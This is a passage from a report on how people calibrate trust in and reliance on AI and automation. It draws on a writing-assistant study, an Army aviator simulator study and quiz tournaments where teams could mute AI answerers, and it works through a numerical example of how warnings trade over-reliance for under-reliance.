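| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance: similarity of the final text to the AI's draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
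| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 |

Trust and usability were significantly lower with PaperTrail, but reliance did not measurably differ. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had asked participants to aim for about 20 minutes per text, and they suggest that learning the new interface may have taken time away from editing.

The reliance score measures how much of the draft people changed, not whether they changed the right parts. Correcting one wrong number in a 300-word text would lower the score by less than 0.01, while rewriting several accurate sentences in a different style would lower it much more. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people correct important errors with little effect on the score. The study shows that lower trust did not lead to more rewriting, but it does not show that people's judgment stayed the same.

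Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found a similar gap in a US Army laboratory. Seventeen Army aviators each did four five-minute simulator trials, tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications all at once. They could turn on automation for any of these tasks. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

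The aviators rated their general tendency to trust technology before the trials and their trust in the automation after each one. Those with a greater tendency to trust technology also trusted this automation more. But neither rating significantly predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they turned it on themselves or whether they accepted a prompt to use it. A study of 17 people could easily miss a moderate relationship, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

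The aviators' circumstances predicted their behaviour better. They were significantly more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. They turned on automation themselves in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 25 of 68 for communications and 24 of 68 for monitoring systems. Someone who relies on automation because they are busy may keep doing so even after a message lowers their trust, since they still have four tasks to do.

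The aviators also used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, despite the threefold difference in error rate. Ranes and colleagues suggest that they may have considered both levels good enough. The aviators' scores also rose with the time they spent using the automation, so this was not clearly over-reliance.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do, and found that the choice of measure often limited what the researchers could conclude. All of the studies took place online or in a laboratory, so none showed whether a remedy still worked after months in an ordinary job.

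### Letting operators set the level of automation

The aviators' simulator also offered to turn on the automation when their performance dropped. Turning it on themselves was more strongly associated with long use than accepting a prompt was. Ranes and colleagues conclude that control matters to operators. Timing could also explain some of the difference, because a prompt appeared only after performance had dropped, leaving less time in the trial to use the automation. Longer use helps only if the automation does the task well.

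The quiz tournaments give a better idea of how well people use such control. On some questions, the AI could answer by itself as soon as it was confident. An early wrong answer lost points and stopped the whole team from answering, so players could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the teams had muted each AI earlier, later or not at all.

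Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting the AI than they would have by letting it answer throughout. On average, these eight got 79% of the benefit that a team with perfect foresight would have had. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much and lost points that the AI would have earned.

The teams' timing was much worse than their overall judgment. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points. The remaining 18% came too early, by an average of about ten questions. The results are estimates, since nobody can know whether a player would have answered correctly if the AI had stayed silent.

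A muted AI could no longer answer for the team, but it still gave advice on the other questions. A personalised assistant could likewise let users stop it from sending emails but still have it draft them. This reduces the harm from a misapplied habit while keeping the assistant's help. But users have to notice that a setting needs changing, and those who have stopped checking are the least likely to. Operators may also set the level badly. In the BRACE experiment described earlier, people did worse when they chose the robot's share of the control themselves than when the software chose it.

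### When people rely too little

Over-reliance was not the main problem that Gor and colleagues reported. When the AI could have corrected a team's wrong answer, the team failed to use its advice 3.9% of the time. When a team started with the right answer, wrong advice led it to change that answer only 1.7% of the time. The percentages have different bases, so they don't show that one mistake was more than twice as common as the other. But both are low, so experienced people working on familiar material clearly don't always trust AI too much.

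The 1.7% counts only cases in which the teams gave up a right answer, so it leaves out some of their over-reliance. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had. They adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of those cases, and the AI was right in only 73.4% of these. The teams therefore accepted many wrong answers without giving up a right one. A guess was better than no answer in a quiz, but someone in the same position in medicine or law might need to stop and ask an expert.

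A remedy that only makes people more suspicious can do more harm than good. The operator from the beginning of the report accepted 76 of 80 right suggestions and 14 of 20 wrong ones. If a warning led them to reject a fifth of the suggestions they would otherwise have accepted, regardless of quality, they would reject about 3 more wrong suggestions but also about 15 more right ones.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
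|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | 76 | 60.8 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | 14 | 11.2 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 56% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 24% |
| Appropriate decisions (of 100) | 82 | 69.6 |

The warning prevents 2.8 wrong acceptances but causes 15.2 wrong rejections, so over-reliance falls but the operator makes about 12 fewer appropriate decisions. It is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong suggestion does more than 5.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true of a drone search for gunmen, but probably not of email filing.

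The quiz teams improved without becoming generally more suspicious. As the tournaments went on, they used more of the AI's correct answers. When their two AI systems disagreed and one was right, the teams chose the right one 75% of the time, up from 27%. The teams picked new AI partners before each round, so some of this improvement may have come from choosing better systems. But they had also seen each system's answers, and could learn which one to believe on each kind of question.
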